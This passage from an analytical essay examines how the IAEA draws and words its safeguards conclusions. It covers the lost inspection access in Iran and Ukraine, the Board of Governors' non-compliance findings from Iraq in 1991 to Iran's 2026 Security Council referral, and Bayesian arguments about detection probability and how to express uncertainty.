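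Iran's argument is weakest on the undamaged sites. It admitted inspectors to nearly all of them between August 2025 and February 2026, when it was already complaining of threats, and then stopped except at Bushehr. Renewed war explains a pause, but it does not so easily explain why inspectors could visit the Bushehr power station in June and September, even though it had come under attack, while laboratories in Tehran stayed closed to them.

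The absence of any reported diversion does not help much either. While inspectors were measuring the uranium, it was good evidence that the material was in place. After June 2025 they had no opportunity to discover a loss at the bombed sites, so there would be no reported diversion whether the uranium was under rubble or in a new workshop. Iran told the Agency in November 2026 that it remained firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed. That may be sincere, but the Agency cannot count it as verification.

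### Ukraine

War has also kept inspectors from reaching declared material in Ukraine. According to the European Union, this prevented the Agency from drawing the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, as it had for at least one earlier year, but Ukraine's outcome was still much better than Iran's.

| | Iran, 2025 | Ukraine, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared material out of inspectors' reach | Yes, at several facilities | Yes, at least some |
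| Origin of the problem | Attacks by Israel and the United States | Russia's invasion |
| Why it continued | Iran gave neither reports nor access for the bombed sites | Conditions outside Ukraine's control |
| Conclusion on declared material | Only for unaffected sites | Yes |
| Broader conclusion | No | No |
| Proliferation concern | Yes | No |

Material went unverified in both countries, but the Agency treated them differently, so its conclusion must depend on more than verification. Differences in the material partly explain the different treatment. Ukraine runs power reactors and has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. The Agency estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium like Iran's into bomb parts within three weeks, but would need at least a month for reactor fuel. A year without inspection is therefore much more serious in Iran, whoever is to blame.

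Who controls the material also matters. Australia's Permanent Mission called on Russia to return control of all Ukrainian nuclear facilities to Ukrainian authorities. If the unverified material is at facilities that Russia holds, Ukraine cannot divert it, and Russia already has nuclear weapons. But Iran controls its bombed sites and can dig there when it chooses.

### Whether the reason for lost access should matter

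One view is that it does not matter why inspectors could not verify the material, because the Secretariat needs evidence to conclude that it remained in peaceful activities. Uranium is equally unverified whether fighting or a state's refusal kept inspectors away.

The opposite view is that the reason the Agency cannot draw a conclusion is itself evidence. A state that has diverted material has a strong motive to keep inspectors away, so a refusal should raise suspicion if an innocent state would probably have let them in, and much less if an innocent state would also have refused. As an invented example, suppose that before access ended there was a 5% chance that the state would divert material.

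| Why inspectors are absent | Chance of this if the state is innocent | Chance of this if it has diverted material | Revised chance of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state refuses in peacetime | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| The state refuses under threat of attack | 60% | 95% | 8% |
| A foreign army holds the site | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In the middle row, the probability of diversion and refusal together is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, and the probability of innocence and refusal together is 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. The revised chance of diversion after a refusal is 0.0475 ÷ (0.0475 + 0.57), or about 8%.

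On these figures, Iran is right that a refusal under threat is far less incriminating than one in peacetime. But an innocent state is less likely to keep inspectors out of undamaged laboratories than out of a bombed tunnel, so a refusal at the laboratories should raise suspicion more. The starting figure also need not be 5%, because Iran has left questions about undeclared material unanswered for years, and this gives the Agency grounds to start higher than it would for Ukraine.

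Nobody knows the real figures, however, and estimating them means judging how a particular government thinks. This is close to assessing motives, which the Agency says it does not do when it analyses how a state could obtain weapons material. If the Secretariat considers why access was lost, it has to rely on some such judgement, and governments already suspicious of the State-level concept are likely to object.

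A good excuse also cannot lower the chance of diversion. In the bottom row, that chance stays at 5% because no one has checked anything. Random sampling cannot deter tampering at a site that inspectors cannot enter, because the people who hold the site know that no item there can be selected.

The reason should therefore affect how worried the Secretariat is, but not whether it counts the material as verified. The Secretariat did roughly this for Iran, where it withheld the conclusion for the unverified material and separately reported a proliferation concern. For Ukraine, it could have drawn a conclusion for the material that inspectors checked, drawn none for the rest, and reported that it had no proliferation concern. It would then have treated both cases in the same form and openly stated how they differed.

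Ukraine could reasonably object to losing part of its conclusion because another country invaded it. Readers who treat every missing conclusion as an accusation would think worse of Ukraine, and an attacker could spoil a rival's safeguards record by bombing or occupying its plants. But under the present practice, the conclusion about Ukraine's declared material appears to cover some material that the Agency could not verify. Publishing a reason beside each missing conclusion would protect Ukraine's reputation better than drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

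## A finding of non-compliance is a separate decision

The Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, separately from the Secretariat's annual conclusions. The Board has found six states in non-compliance, including Iran in two separate cases twenty years apart. Neither the Agency's Statute nor any safeguards agreement defines "non-compliance", as Trevor Findlay found in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center.

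### Two legal routes

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it and "shall report" it to all member states, the United Nations Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. It may also recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights. The Security Council decides on anything harsher, such as general economic sanctions.

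The other route is paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements, which became Article 19 in Iran's agreement. It applies when the Board judges that the Agency "is not able to verify" that no material that should be under safeguards has been diverted. The Board "may" then make the same reports. Before acting, it must consider how much assurance the safeguards already applied have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

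Paragraph 19 does not require the Board to show that the state broke a rule, or even that any material is missing. The Agency might be unable to verify because of a refusal of access, a war, or a change at a plant. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that the Agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and one in Pakistan, but he made clear that he was not reporting a breach. Pakistan had begun making its own fuel, outside safeguards, and India's case was similar. After both governments accepted additional safeguards, the Agency could verify the reactors again. Paragraph 19 does not apply to the item-specific agreements that covered these reactors, but the distinction between a breach and a failure to verify is the same under both.

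When the Secretariat draws no conclusion about a state, it acknowledges much the same thing that paragraph 19 describes, but this has no legal effect until the Board adopts it. Read literally, the paragraph would let the Board report the small states with original small quantities protocols, since the Agency has little basis for verifying anything in those states. The Board has not reported them, and the word "may" in the paragraph means it does not have to.

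### Who decides, and on what evidence

The Secretariat supplies the evidence and the Board decides. The Statute requires only a simple majority of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so the votes of 17 of the 35 members were enough to find Syria in non-compliance. The Board prefers to decide by consensus and usually votes only when it cannot.

No document sets a standard of proof. The Agency's 2001 glossary defined non-compliance as a "violation by a State of a safeguards agreement", which only restates the term. The Secretariat has long held that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible, and that it must draw "reasonable" inferences from all available information.

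There is also no threshold for how much obstruction amounts to a breach. A television interviewer asked Hans Blix about this when he was leading United Nations inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Blix said that one flat tyre on an Iraqi escort's car was an accident but two or three on the same trip might be serious, and when asked where he drew the line, he put it "somewhere between one and two".

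Until 2003 the Director General used the word "non-compliance" when he reported a violation. In Iran's case Mohamed ElBaradei wrote "breach" instead. The Agency's lawyers had advised him that the two terms meant the same thing and that he could choose whether to use either. He was trying not to prejudge the Board's decision, because the United States wanted a finding that would send Iran straight to the Security Council. His successor also left "non-compliance" out of his reports on Syria.

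Australia's delegation objected that avoiding the word "non-compliance" was itself a political judgement. Findlay defends the practice because the Board has to take responsibility for the decision. His argument is persuasive as long as the Secretariat describes the facts fully, because then the Board can't use the missing word as an excuse for not acting.

### The Board's findings

The table lists the finding that opened each case. The Board later made further findings against Iraq and North Korea.

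| Finding | Evidence | What the Board found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War revealed a hidden weapons programme | Non-compliance | Report to the Security Council, which had already ordered Iraq to disarm |
| Romania, June 1992 | The new government disclosed that its predecessor had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium; inspectors confirmed it | Non-compliance, in a statement by the Board's chairman | Report to the Council "for information purposes" |
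| North Korea, April 1993 | Plutonium samples contradicted its declaration; it refused a special inspection | Non-compliance; the resolution cited both Article XII.C and Article 19 | The Council called on it to comply; sanctions came only after its first nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya, March 2004 | Libya disclosed a secret enrichment programme and weapon design documents; inspectors checked its account | Non-compliance | Report to the Council for information only; Board closed the case in 2008 |
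| Iran, September 2005 | Iran had concealed enrichment and other nuclear work | "Many failures and breaches" that constitute non-compliance | Report to the Council in February 2006; sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | The Secretariat judged that a bombed building was very likely a reactor | Non-compliance, for not declaring the reactor or providing its design | Report to the Council, which had not acted by 2015 |
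| Iran, June 2025 | Iran had not explained undeclared material and activities | Non-compliance; also "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion | Report to the Council in September 2026 |

The Board waited more than four months to report Iran to the Security Council after its 2005 finding and almost fifteen months after its 2025 finding, although the Statute makes the report sound automatic. When it made the 2005 finding, the Board also declared that Iran's activities raised questions "within the competence" of the Security Council. That phrase comes from a different article of the Statute, III.B.4, which allows the Agency to notify the Council without finding a breach.

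There is also no set procedure for ending a non-compliance case. In 2009 the Secretariat regarded Iraq as compliant, but nobody had formally told the Security Council. A letter from the Director General ended the matter in 2010 and helped the Council lift its remaining weapons-related sanctions. The Board ended Libya's case with a resolution. A state found non-compliant can still receive the broader conclusion later, as Libya did.

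### South Korea and Egypt

The Board has also considered failures to report without finding non-compliance. In August 2004 South Korea told the Agency about an experiment it should have declared, in which scientists at a research institute used lasers in 2000 to produce about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Inspectors then learned of other undeclared work, including uranium conversion in the 1980s and the irradiation of 2.5 kg of depleted uranium to study plutonium separation. South Korea gave details of a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979–81 only after the Agency asked about it. The government said it had not known about or authorised any of this work.

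ElBaradei reported in November 2004 that South Korea's failures to report were "a matter of serious concern". The Board agreed with him but adopted no resolution. Its chair noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign of continuing experiments.

Pierre Goldschmidt, the Agency's head of safeguards at the time, later criticised this outcome in *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* (2009). As Findlay reports, Goldschmidt thought South Korea had clearly been in non-compliance. The country had not acknowledged the plutonium work in 1999, and it had refused requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. His account makes it harder to dismiss the experiments as an oversight that the government corrected as soon as it found out.

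South Korea received the broader conclusion for 2007, by which time it had applied its additional protocol for several years and the Secretariat had found no indication of remaining undeclared material or activities. This did not clear it of the earlier failures, because the conclusion covered the state of affairs in 2007. A finding of non-compliance would have covered the experiments and the failure to report them.

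Egypt's case began when Agency staff noticed unreported nuclear work in scientific publications. The work included extracting and converting uranium, irradiating uranium targets, and reprocessing, and some of it was 15 to 40 years old. In February 2005 ElBaradei said Egypt's "repeated failures" to report were a matter of concern. The Board again endorsed his report without adopting a resolution.

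In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from an Egyptian nuclear site. Egypt suggested that contaminated transport containers had brought them into the country. The Secretariat had still not identified the source when it published its Statement for 2008. In that Statement it declared the older issues no longer outstanding and drew the usual conclusion about declared material. Goldschmidt accepted that the conclusion was technically correct but called it "misleading", because it reassured readers without addressing the undeclared material.

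### Syria's destroyed building

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007. The following April, the United States gave the Agency information that the building had been an unfinished nuclear reactor. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had razed the ruins and put up a new building. The head of Syria's atomic energy commission said that the original building had been for missile production.

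Samples from the site contained particles of chemically processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs. Syria would not show inspectors the debris or provide documents to support its account, and it refused further visits.

In May 2011 the Secretariat reported that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". Its features resembled those of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor like North Korea's at Yongbyon, and could not have served the purpose Syria claimed. The site had the cooling water and electricity that a reactor needs, and photographs and satellite images showed efforts at concealment before and after the bombing. One experienced inspector, Yousry Abushady, thought a reactor there was impossible. The Department of Safeguards heard his objections and overruled him.

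The annual conclusions contain no estimates of probability like "very likely." The Secretariat's reports on individual cases have been more explicit about its confidence. In 2008 it explained that it called Libya's statements "consistent" with its findings when the available information supported them, and "not inconsistent" when it had too little information to confirm them but nothing credible contradicted them. It acknowledged that its confidence was lower when it used the second term.

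The Board left the qualification out of its finding on 9 June 2011. It found that Syria had built a reactor without declaring it and had failed to provide design information, which constituted non-compliance. The Board had to make a yes-or-no decision based on a judgement of probability, with no rule about how probable a breach must be. Acting on a strong probability was sensible, because insisting on certainty would have rewarded Syria for demolishing the evidence.

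Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, thought the Agency should have demanded a special inspection first, since a refusal would have given the Board a clearer breach to report. ElBaradei had seen no obvious legal basis for one. Findlay finds that reasoning odd, because the Agency already had enough evidence of undeclared activity to justify a request.

### Iran's declared material and its undeclared sites

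For years after the 2005 finding, the Director General ended reports on Iran by stating that the Agency was continuing to verify that nobody had diverted Iran's declared material, but could give no credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material. In 2010 Yukiya Amano, then Director General, refused Iran's request to use the standard wording of the annual conclusions, which would have left only the favourable first part of that statement.

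The disagreement grew more serious after 2019, when the IAEA began pressing Iran about traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment of the possible presence or use of undeclared material. The IAEA completed it on 31 May 2025 and assessed that three locations, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also reported that Iran had obstructed verification by sanitising sites and excluding experienced inspectors.

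The Board responded on 12 June, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Its resolution, quoted in the IAEA's report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), used both legal formulas. One paragraph found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance. The next found, consistent with Article 19, that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. These findings address different matters from each other and from the Secretariat's conclusion for 2024 that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful activities.

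| Statement | Made by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities in 2024 | Secretariat | The material in Iran's accounts |
| Iran is in non-compliance | Board | Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities |
| The Agency is not able to verify that there has been no diversion | Board | All material that Iran should have put under safeguards, declared or not |

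Suppose a state has declared 1,000 kg of uranium and once secretly used another 10 kg (the figures are invented). Inspectors could verify all 1,000 kg, and their conclusion about declared material would be correct, but they still could not establish what had happened to the 10 kg. If the state refused to explain, it would breach its duty to cooperate. Better accounting for the 1,000 kg would not change either finding.

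The apparent contradiction comes from reading the conclusion about declared material as confirmation that a state is complying in general. Iran had an interest in encouraging that reading, as its 2010 request showed. After June 2025, the IAEA lost access to bombed sites, which weakened even the conclusion about declared material, but that was a new problem. A year later, the IAEA described its inability to check Iran's enriched uranium as a matter of "compliance with the NPT Safeguards Agreement", which came close to the term "non-compliance" that the Secretariat normally leaves to the Board.

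### Whether the Board has too much discretion

In *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, Goldschmidt complained that the meaning of "non-compliance" was still "uncertain and subject to debate" more than 35 years after the model agreement. He argued that Iran had exploited the Agency's inconsistent handling of the Iranian, Libyan, South Korean and Egyptian cases.

The Board's decisions on Romania and South Korea are the hardest to reconcile. Both cases involved laboratory quantities, and both governments reported the work themselves and cooperated with inspectors. If anything, South Korea's undeclared work was more varied and its earlier conduct less open, yet the Board found only Romania in non-compliance. One difference is that Romania's new government was exposing the regime it had replaced and, according to ElBaradei, wanted to discredit the former Communist president. South Korea lobbied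 hard in Washington against a report to the Security Council because it did not want to be grouped with North Korea and Iran.

Iran's first case also shows governments bargaining over a finding. John Bolton, then a senior US arms control official, hoped to bring Iran before the Security Council by June 2003, when the Agency had barely begun its investigation. In November 2004 France, Germany and the United Kingdom promised not to support a referral if Iran suspended enrichment, and the Board put off its decision again. The Director General's reports had contained the evidence of past concealment for a year. The Board's timing therefore depended more on the negotiations than on whether Iran had broken its agreement.

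Findlay also takes the Board's votes as evidence of growing politicisation. Support for a finding fell from 31 members on Iraq to 28 on North Korea, 22 on Iran in 2005 and 17 on Syria. But the cases also became harder to prove. Inspectors in Iraq had uncovered a weapons programme, while in Syria they had an emptied site and a disputed reconstruction of what had stood there. Some governments may have abstained because they were unsure. Support also did not fall steadily, since 27 members voted to report Iran in February 2006, months after 22 had voted for the finding.

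Findlay nevertheless wants the Board to keep its discretion. He thinks no definition would settle the marginal cases, and the Agency needs room for diplomacy. Discretion also lets the Board distinguish a few milligrams of nuclear material in a laboratory from a weapons programme, and consider whether the state is correcting the problem. The mild treatment of Libya gave other governments a reason to confess. If the Board reported every disclosure to the Security Council, a government that discovered an old experiment would have more reason to hide it.

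These are good reasons to vary the consequences of a breach, but weaker reasons not to call it a breach. In the cases of Romania and Libya, the Board found non-compliance, acknowledged that the state was correcting the problem, and reported the finding to the Security Council for information only. It could have done the same for South Korea and Egypt. The Statute makes this harder than it should be, because it requires the Board to report every finding to the Security Council. A Board that wants to spare a state the embarrassment of being reported may avoid the word "non-compliance".

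### The Security Council and Iran in 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against, and one member did not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States had proposed the resolution. The draft asked Grossi to send the Council "this resolution and the previously adopted resolutions".

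Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry replied that any supposed non-compliance was a result of the American and Israeli attacks. That is a serious argument about the bombed facilities, but the attacks cannot explain the finding of June 2025, because the Board made it before they began, about a failure to cooperate that went back to 2019.

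The Board had already found non-compliance, which Article XII.C requires it to report, and Article 19 permits a report when the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. These articles do not support the claim that the referral "lacks a legal basis", which China, Russia and Iran also made in a joint statement quoted in Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Their stronger objection, that the referral could politicise a technical dispute, is about whether it was wise.

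The Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act, because China and Russia can veto any resolution. The Council's older sanctions, suspended by the 2015 deal, had already returned in 2025, so the referral exposed Iran to less additional pressure than in 2006. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 24 September that his country was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

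## Whether the conclusions grade confidence or scope

The Secretariat's two conclusions are claims of different scope, not degrees of confidence in the same claim. For some states, the Secretariat concludes that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For states with the broader conclusion, it concludes that all nuclear material did, including any undeclared material.

### A larger claim needs more evidence

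A claim that adds something to another claim can't be more probable than the original on the same evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence makes it 99% probable that a state's declared material is still in peaceful use, and 95% probable that the state has no hidden weapons programme. If the two claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. Better evidence about hidden activity could raise that figure, but not above 99%.

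The Secretariat therefore needs more evidence for the broader conclusion, which it gets from the additional protocol and a long evaluation. A larger claim is less likely to be true, and the extra evidence at least partly makes up for that. The wording doesn't show whether the Agency is more confident about all the nuclear material in Japan or about the declared nuclear material in Brazil.

The broader conclusion allows the Agency to inspect declared plants less often, so it doesn't mean that inspectors have examined the declared material more closely. The IAEA's glossary, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, also allows longer detection times in a state with this conclusion.

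A claim can be certain but so narrow that readers learn almost nothing from it. For example, some states have no declared nuclear material, so the conclusion that their declared material remained in peaceful activities could not be false. Bytchkov and Carlson think the standard wording is not accurate enough for these states.

The IAEA changes the claim and does not state its confidence, whereas other organisations keep the claim fixed and can change their stated confidence in it when new evidence arrives. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, can call a statement "likely" in one assessment and "very likely" in the next, and it defines both terms as ranges of probability. Intelligence analysts often state whether they hold a judgement with low, moderate or high confidence.

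The IAEA does use confidence as a threshold. In the NTI collection, Bytchkov and Cooley explain that the Agency draws the broader conclusion when it has "sufficiently high confidence" that a state's declarations are correct and complete. Readers can infer that the Agency has reached that level for some states and not, or not yet, for others. But the threshold has no number, and the Agency words the conclusion the same way whether its confidence barely meets the threshold or far exceeds it.

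### From "no indication" to "remained"

The Secretariat searches for signs of a breach and, if it finds none, concludes that the material remained in peaceful activities. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, this step relies on a hypothesis the Agency has used throughout its history, that a breach will leave physical traces or information that inspectors should be able to detect. They add that the conclusion's credibility depends on how effective the Agency's methods are.

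The hypothesis could fail in two ways. A state that cheats carefully might leave very few signs, or it might leave signs that the Agency does not notice or understand. In either case the Agency would find "no indication", as it would for an innocent state.

The IAEA can also report "no indication" when inspectors have noticed something odd. In a booklet with figures up to 1982, the IAEA reported that it found numerous anomalies every year. Most were minor, with causes such as printing errors, measurement errors and instrument failures, and the Agency had resolved them all. According to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015), an indication prevents the broader conclusion if, in the Agency's judgement, it would raise a proliferation concern. If analysts wrongly dismiss a real sign as harmless, the Secretariat will still report that it found no indication.

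### The same finding after a strong and a weak search

Bayes' rule shows how much the quality of the search matters. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 states (2%) have a hidden weapons programme, and that the search produces a false alarm in 5% of the 9,800 states that don't. It then finds nothing in the other 9,310 states without a programme.

If the search catches 90% of hidden programmes, it misses 20 of the 200. It finds nothing in 9,330 states, and 20 of those, about 0.2%, have a hidden programme. If it catches only 20% of programmes, it misses 160. It finds nothing in 9,470 states, and about 1.7% of those have a hidden programme.

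In general, if p is the chance of a hidden programme before the search, d is the chance that the search would detect one, and f is the chance of a false alarm, then

chance of a hidden programme after finding nothing = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table applies this formula to an ordinary state and to one that gives more cause for suspicion. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that the search would detect a programme | Remaining chance if it was 2% before | Remaining chance if it was 20% before |
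|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 1.7% | 17.4% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 20.0% |

The Secretariat could write "found no indication" in all of these cases. In the bottom row, the search is as likely to raise an alarm about an innocent state as about a guilty one, so finding nothing does not change the probability of a hidden programme. The probability after a search also depends on the probability before it. A suspicious state that passes the strongest search in the table is still more likely to have a hidden programme (2.6%) than an ordinary state that passes a search with a 20% chance of detection (1.7%).

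The difference between 0.2% and 1.7% seems small for one state, but it adds up across many. The Secretariat drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2024. If each had a 0.2% chance of a hidden programme, the expected number among them would be about 0.16, so there would most likely be none. At 1.7%, it would be about 1.3.

Repeated searches can make up for a weak method. If a search with a 20% chance of detecting a hidden programme finds nothing ten years in a row, and the results are independent, the chance that one exists falls from 2% to about 0.4%. But the results may not be independent. If the Agency misses an underground workshop because it leaves nothing visible to satellites, it will probably miss the workshop for the same reason every year, and ten clean results might be little more informative than one.

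An alarm does not prove guilt either. With the 90% search, 180 guilty states and 490 innocent ones would set off an alarm, so only about 27% of alarms would be genuine. That is a good reason to investigate an anomaly before treating it as a concern. For its checks on declared material, the IAEA used a false alarm rate of 5% to calculate sample sizes, but it expected far fewer false alarms in the end because inspectors would follow up each anomaly and rule out innocent causes.

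### Different states with the same conclusion

For 2014, the IAEA Secretariat concluded that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities for 54 states without an additional protocol, including Brazil, Iran, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Syria. San Marino could not have received the broader conclusion without a protocol, even if it had hidden nothing and answered every question.

A state's refusal to bring a protocol into force is weak evidence of dishonesty. An honest state can bring one into force, but its government may object to the protocol for reasons other than having something to hide. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in *A Four-Dimensional Picture of Nuclear Safeguards and Safeguards Culture*, note that each state without a protocol has explained its decision.

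The evidence on declared material also varied widely among these 54 states. In Iran, inspectors had roughly doubled their verification work to monitor an interim nuclear deal. In Syria, the Agency postponed its check of the inventory at a research reactor in Damascus because of the security situation and the small amount of material there. It drew the same conclusion about declared material for both countries. The small amount in Syria makes the postponement less serious, but someone who read only the conclusion would not know that Iran had been inspected far more than Syria.

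The Secretariat did distinguish Iran in another way, by adding to the Statement for 2014 that it had been unable to conclude that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful activities. The same was true of Brazil, San Marino and every other state in the group, but the Secretariat wrote it only about Iran, so readers could tell that the Agency was more worried about Iran. The Statement had no such sentence about Syria, although the Agency still thought it very likely that Syria had built an undeclared reactor and said so in the background section.

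States with an additional protocol can also be hard to tell apart. Iraq and Switzerland were both among the 53 states for which the Secretariat's evaluation "remained ongoing" in 2014. An evaluation may be unfinished because a large nuclear industry takes years to assess, because analysts have not reached the state yet, or because they have found something that the government will not explain. The Statement did not give the reason for each state. Omitting the reason protects a state from public suspicion while the Agency checks a lead that may come to nothing, but it also makes a state with a serious unanswered question look the same as one that analysts have not reached.

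A state's conclusion can also change because the Agency's practice has changed. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, before 1991 the Agency carried out no verification in states with small quantities protocols and drew no conclusions about them. It later included these states in the conclusion on declared material, and for 2024 it withheld that conclusion from those that still had the original protocol text. A small state could have gone from no conclusion to a good one and back to none without ever acquiring nuclear material.

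### What the Agency has said about uncertainty

The Agency used to be more open about the limits of its confidence. In the NTI collection, Hibbs, Kuchinov, Rockwood and Tuzov write that the Agency cautioned in some early annual reports that the Safeguards Statement was not absolute. It explained that the level of assurance for a particular plant or state depended on the type of agreement, the cooperation of the government and plant operators, and the Agency's staff and equipment.

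In its booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA also acknowledged that "no system is able to detect diversion with 100% certainty" and that its target of 90 to 95% detection applied only to material accounting. It had no satisfactory way to calculate how much cameras and seals added, so it could not give an overall detection probability for a plant that used them alongside accounting. At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, it had set its goal as high as five significant quantities and said that the loss of one might go undetected. It also said inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported facilities.

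The booklet even included figures showing that in 1979 inspectors carried out only 39% of the routine inspection effort the Agency had agreed with states under the treaty, and in 1981 about 54%. The Agency maintained that it had still largely met its quantity goals at most of the sensitive plants. Readers could at least compare the Agency's "reasonable to conclude" with the amount of inspection behind it.

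After the discovery of Iraq's programme, the Secretariat admitted in its Statement for 1991 that it could miss breaches, especially at undeclared sites. According to Hibbs and his co-authors, the Agency said in its 2002 framework for integrated safeguards that all safeguards conclusions are subject to uncertainty. The Agency therefore planned to reduce inspections based on a conclusion it knew might be wrong. This is reasonable if the remaining inspections can catch a mistake.

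The Statement for 2014 contained no comparable reservation. Its published background explained how little the Agency could do without an additional protocol and listed general problems, such as states with no proper system for accounting for nuclear material. It did not connect those problems to the strength of the conclusion for any particular state. Readers can tell the scope of each conclusion from the way states are grouped by agreement, but they have no similar guide to the Agency's confidence.

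The Agency usually calls its standard "credible assurance". The IAEA (2013) applied the term both to the finding that nobody had diverted declared material and to the absence of undeclared activities, without attaching a number to either. It used the same term even though inspectors can calculate their chance of detecting a loss from a store but not their chance of detecting undeclared activities across a whole country.

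### Attempts to calculate detection probabilities

*Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, suggests four methods for estimating the missing figure. The aim is to help the Agency divide its budget between declared plants, where it can calculate the benefit of an extra inspection, and the search for secret ones, where it can't.

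The simplest way to estimate the chance of detecting a secret plant is by analogy with declared plants. If the full set of measures at declared plants gives a 90% chance of detection, analysts assume that the full set against secret plants does too. With half the measures, they assume 45%. The paper concedes that these figures would be almost impossible to validate. There is also little reason to expect the two probabilities to match, since inspectors already know where a declared plant is.

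Another method uses Bayes' rule. The Agency already has a list of the signs that each kind of nuclear work tends to produce. Analysts would estimate how often each sign appears when a state is doing that work and how often it appears anyway. They would then calculate the probability of a secret programme from the signs they had found, and raise an alarm if that probability exceeded a set threshold. They could estimate how often the method would miss a real programme by simulating many combinations of signs. They would still need a starting probability, and Listner and his co-authors describe how to set one as an unsolved problem.

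Analysts could also estimate the detection probability from past cases. If the Agency had detected nine secret programmes and missed one, the estimate would be 90%. The paper warns that there are few cases to count. Missed programmes are also likely to be left out, because nobody may have discovered them yet, so the estimate would tend to be too high.

The last method divides the work into five stages, from planning and collecting information to analysing it and passing it on. A mistake at any stage can cause the Agency to miss a programme. If each stage works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole process works 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. The estimate for each stage would still be partly guesswork, but the method could show the Agency where to improve, since hiring more analysts will not help much if the relevant information never reaches them.

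Listner and colleagues also use detection probability to model deterrence. In their model, a state gains d if it secretly obtains weapons material and loses b if the Agency catches it. If β is the chance of escaping detection, and false alarms cause the state no loss, the state gains on average from cheating only when dβ is greater than b(1 − β). When b is nine times d, the chance of detection must be below 10% for this to hold.

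A search with a 20% chance of detection could therefore deter such a state, even though finding nothing in one search would give other governments little new reassurance. If those governments knew that the state valued the outcomes this way, they could start with a lower estimate of the chance that it had a hidden programme. But that confidence would come from their view of the state's motives, which the Agency says it does not assess.

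Renda, Cojazzi and Kim (2016), in *How Much is Enough?*, used search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects, to ask how much effort the Agency should devote to finding undeclared activities. They warned that underestimating a state's capabilities could lead analysts to miss a programme or find it too late. In his master's thesis, *A Quantitative Risk Assessment for the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Crevar (2024) called qualitative assessments of proliferation risk ineffective and proposed replacing them with numerical ones.

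Under Bytchkov and Carlson's suggestion, which needs no numbers, the Secretariat would state whether it could confirm that a state was complying with its safeguards agreement, and give the reason if it could not. This would be part of a larger reform in which every state had an additional protocol and also declared its military nuclear work. Giving reasons would distinguish a state awaiting evaluation from one that refused to answer questions. But a confirmation of compliance would be a very large claim, and without some account of the search, readers would know no more than they do now about how far to trust it.

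### Objections to publishing a number

A precise figure could make the Agency seem to know more than it does. In the earlier example, suppose experts can say only that the chance of a hidden programme before the search is between 1% and 5%, and that the chance of detecting one is between 20% and 90%. After a search that finds nothing, the remaining chance could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 4.2%. Printing "0.2%" beside a country's name would hide that range, and governments might treat a country at 0.4% as twice as suspicious.

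This is a good argument against a single figure, but it does not justify leaving out the uncertainty. "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" sounds more certain than any of those percentages. Bytchkov and Carlson point out that evaluating a state involves much expert judgement, and that member states still lack a transparent way to see how effective safeguards are. A wide range, or a plain description of what the Agency could not check, would be more honest than a precise figure or an unqualified sentence.

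Discrimination between states is a harder problem. The IAEA wrote in its booklet that its Statute forbids it to discriminate and that an international secretariat cannot speculate about states' intentions. It therefore assumes that any state might divert material, and compared this to airport security, where everyone goes through the same check. Giving one state a starting probability of 2% and another 20% would amount to an official rating of their trustworthiness. Listner and colleagues conclude that a fair method must use the same starting probability for every state, but admit that this "hardly reflects reality".

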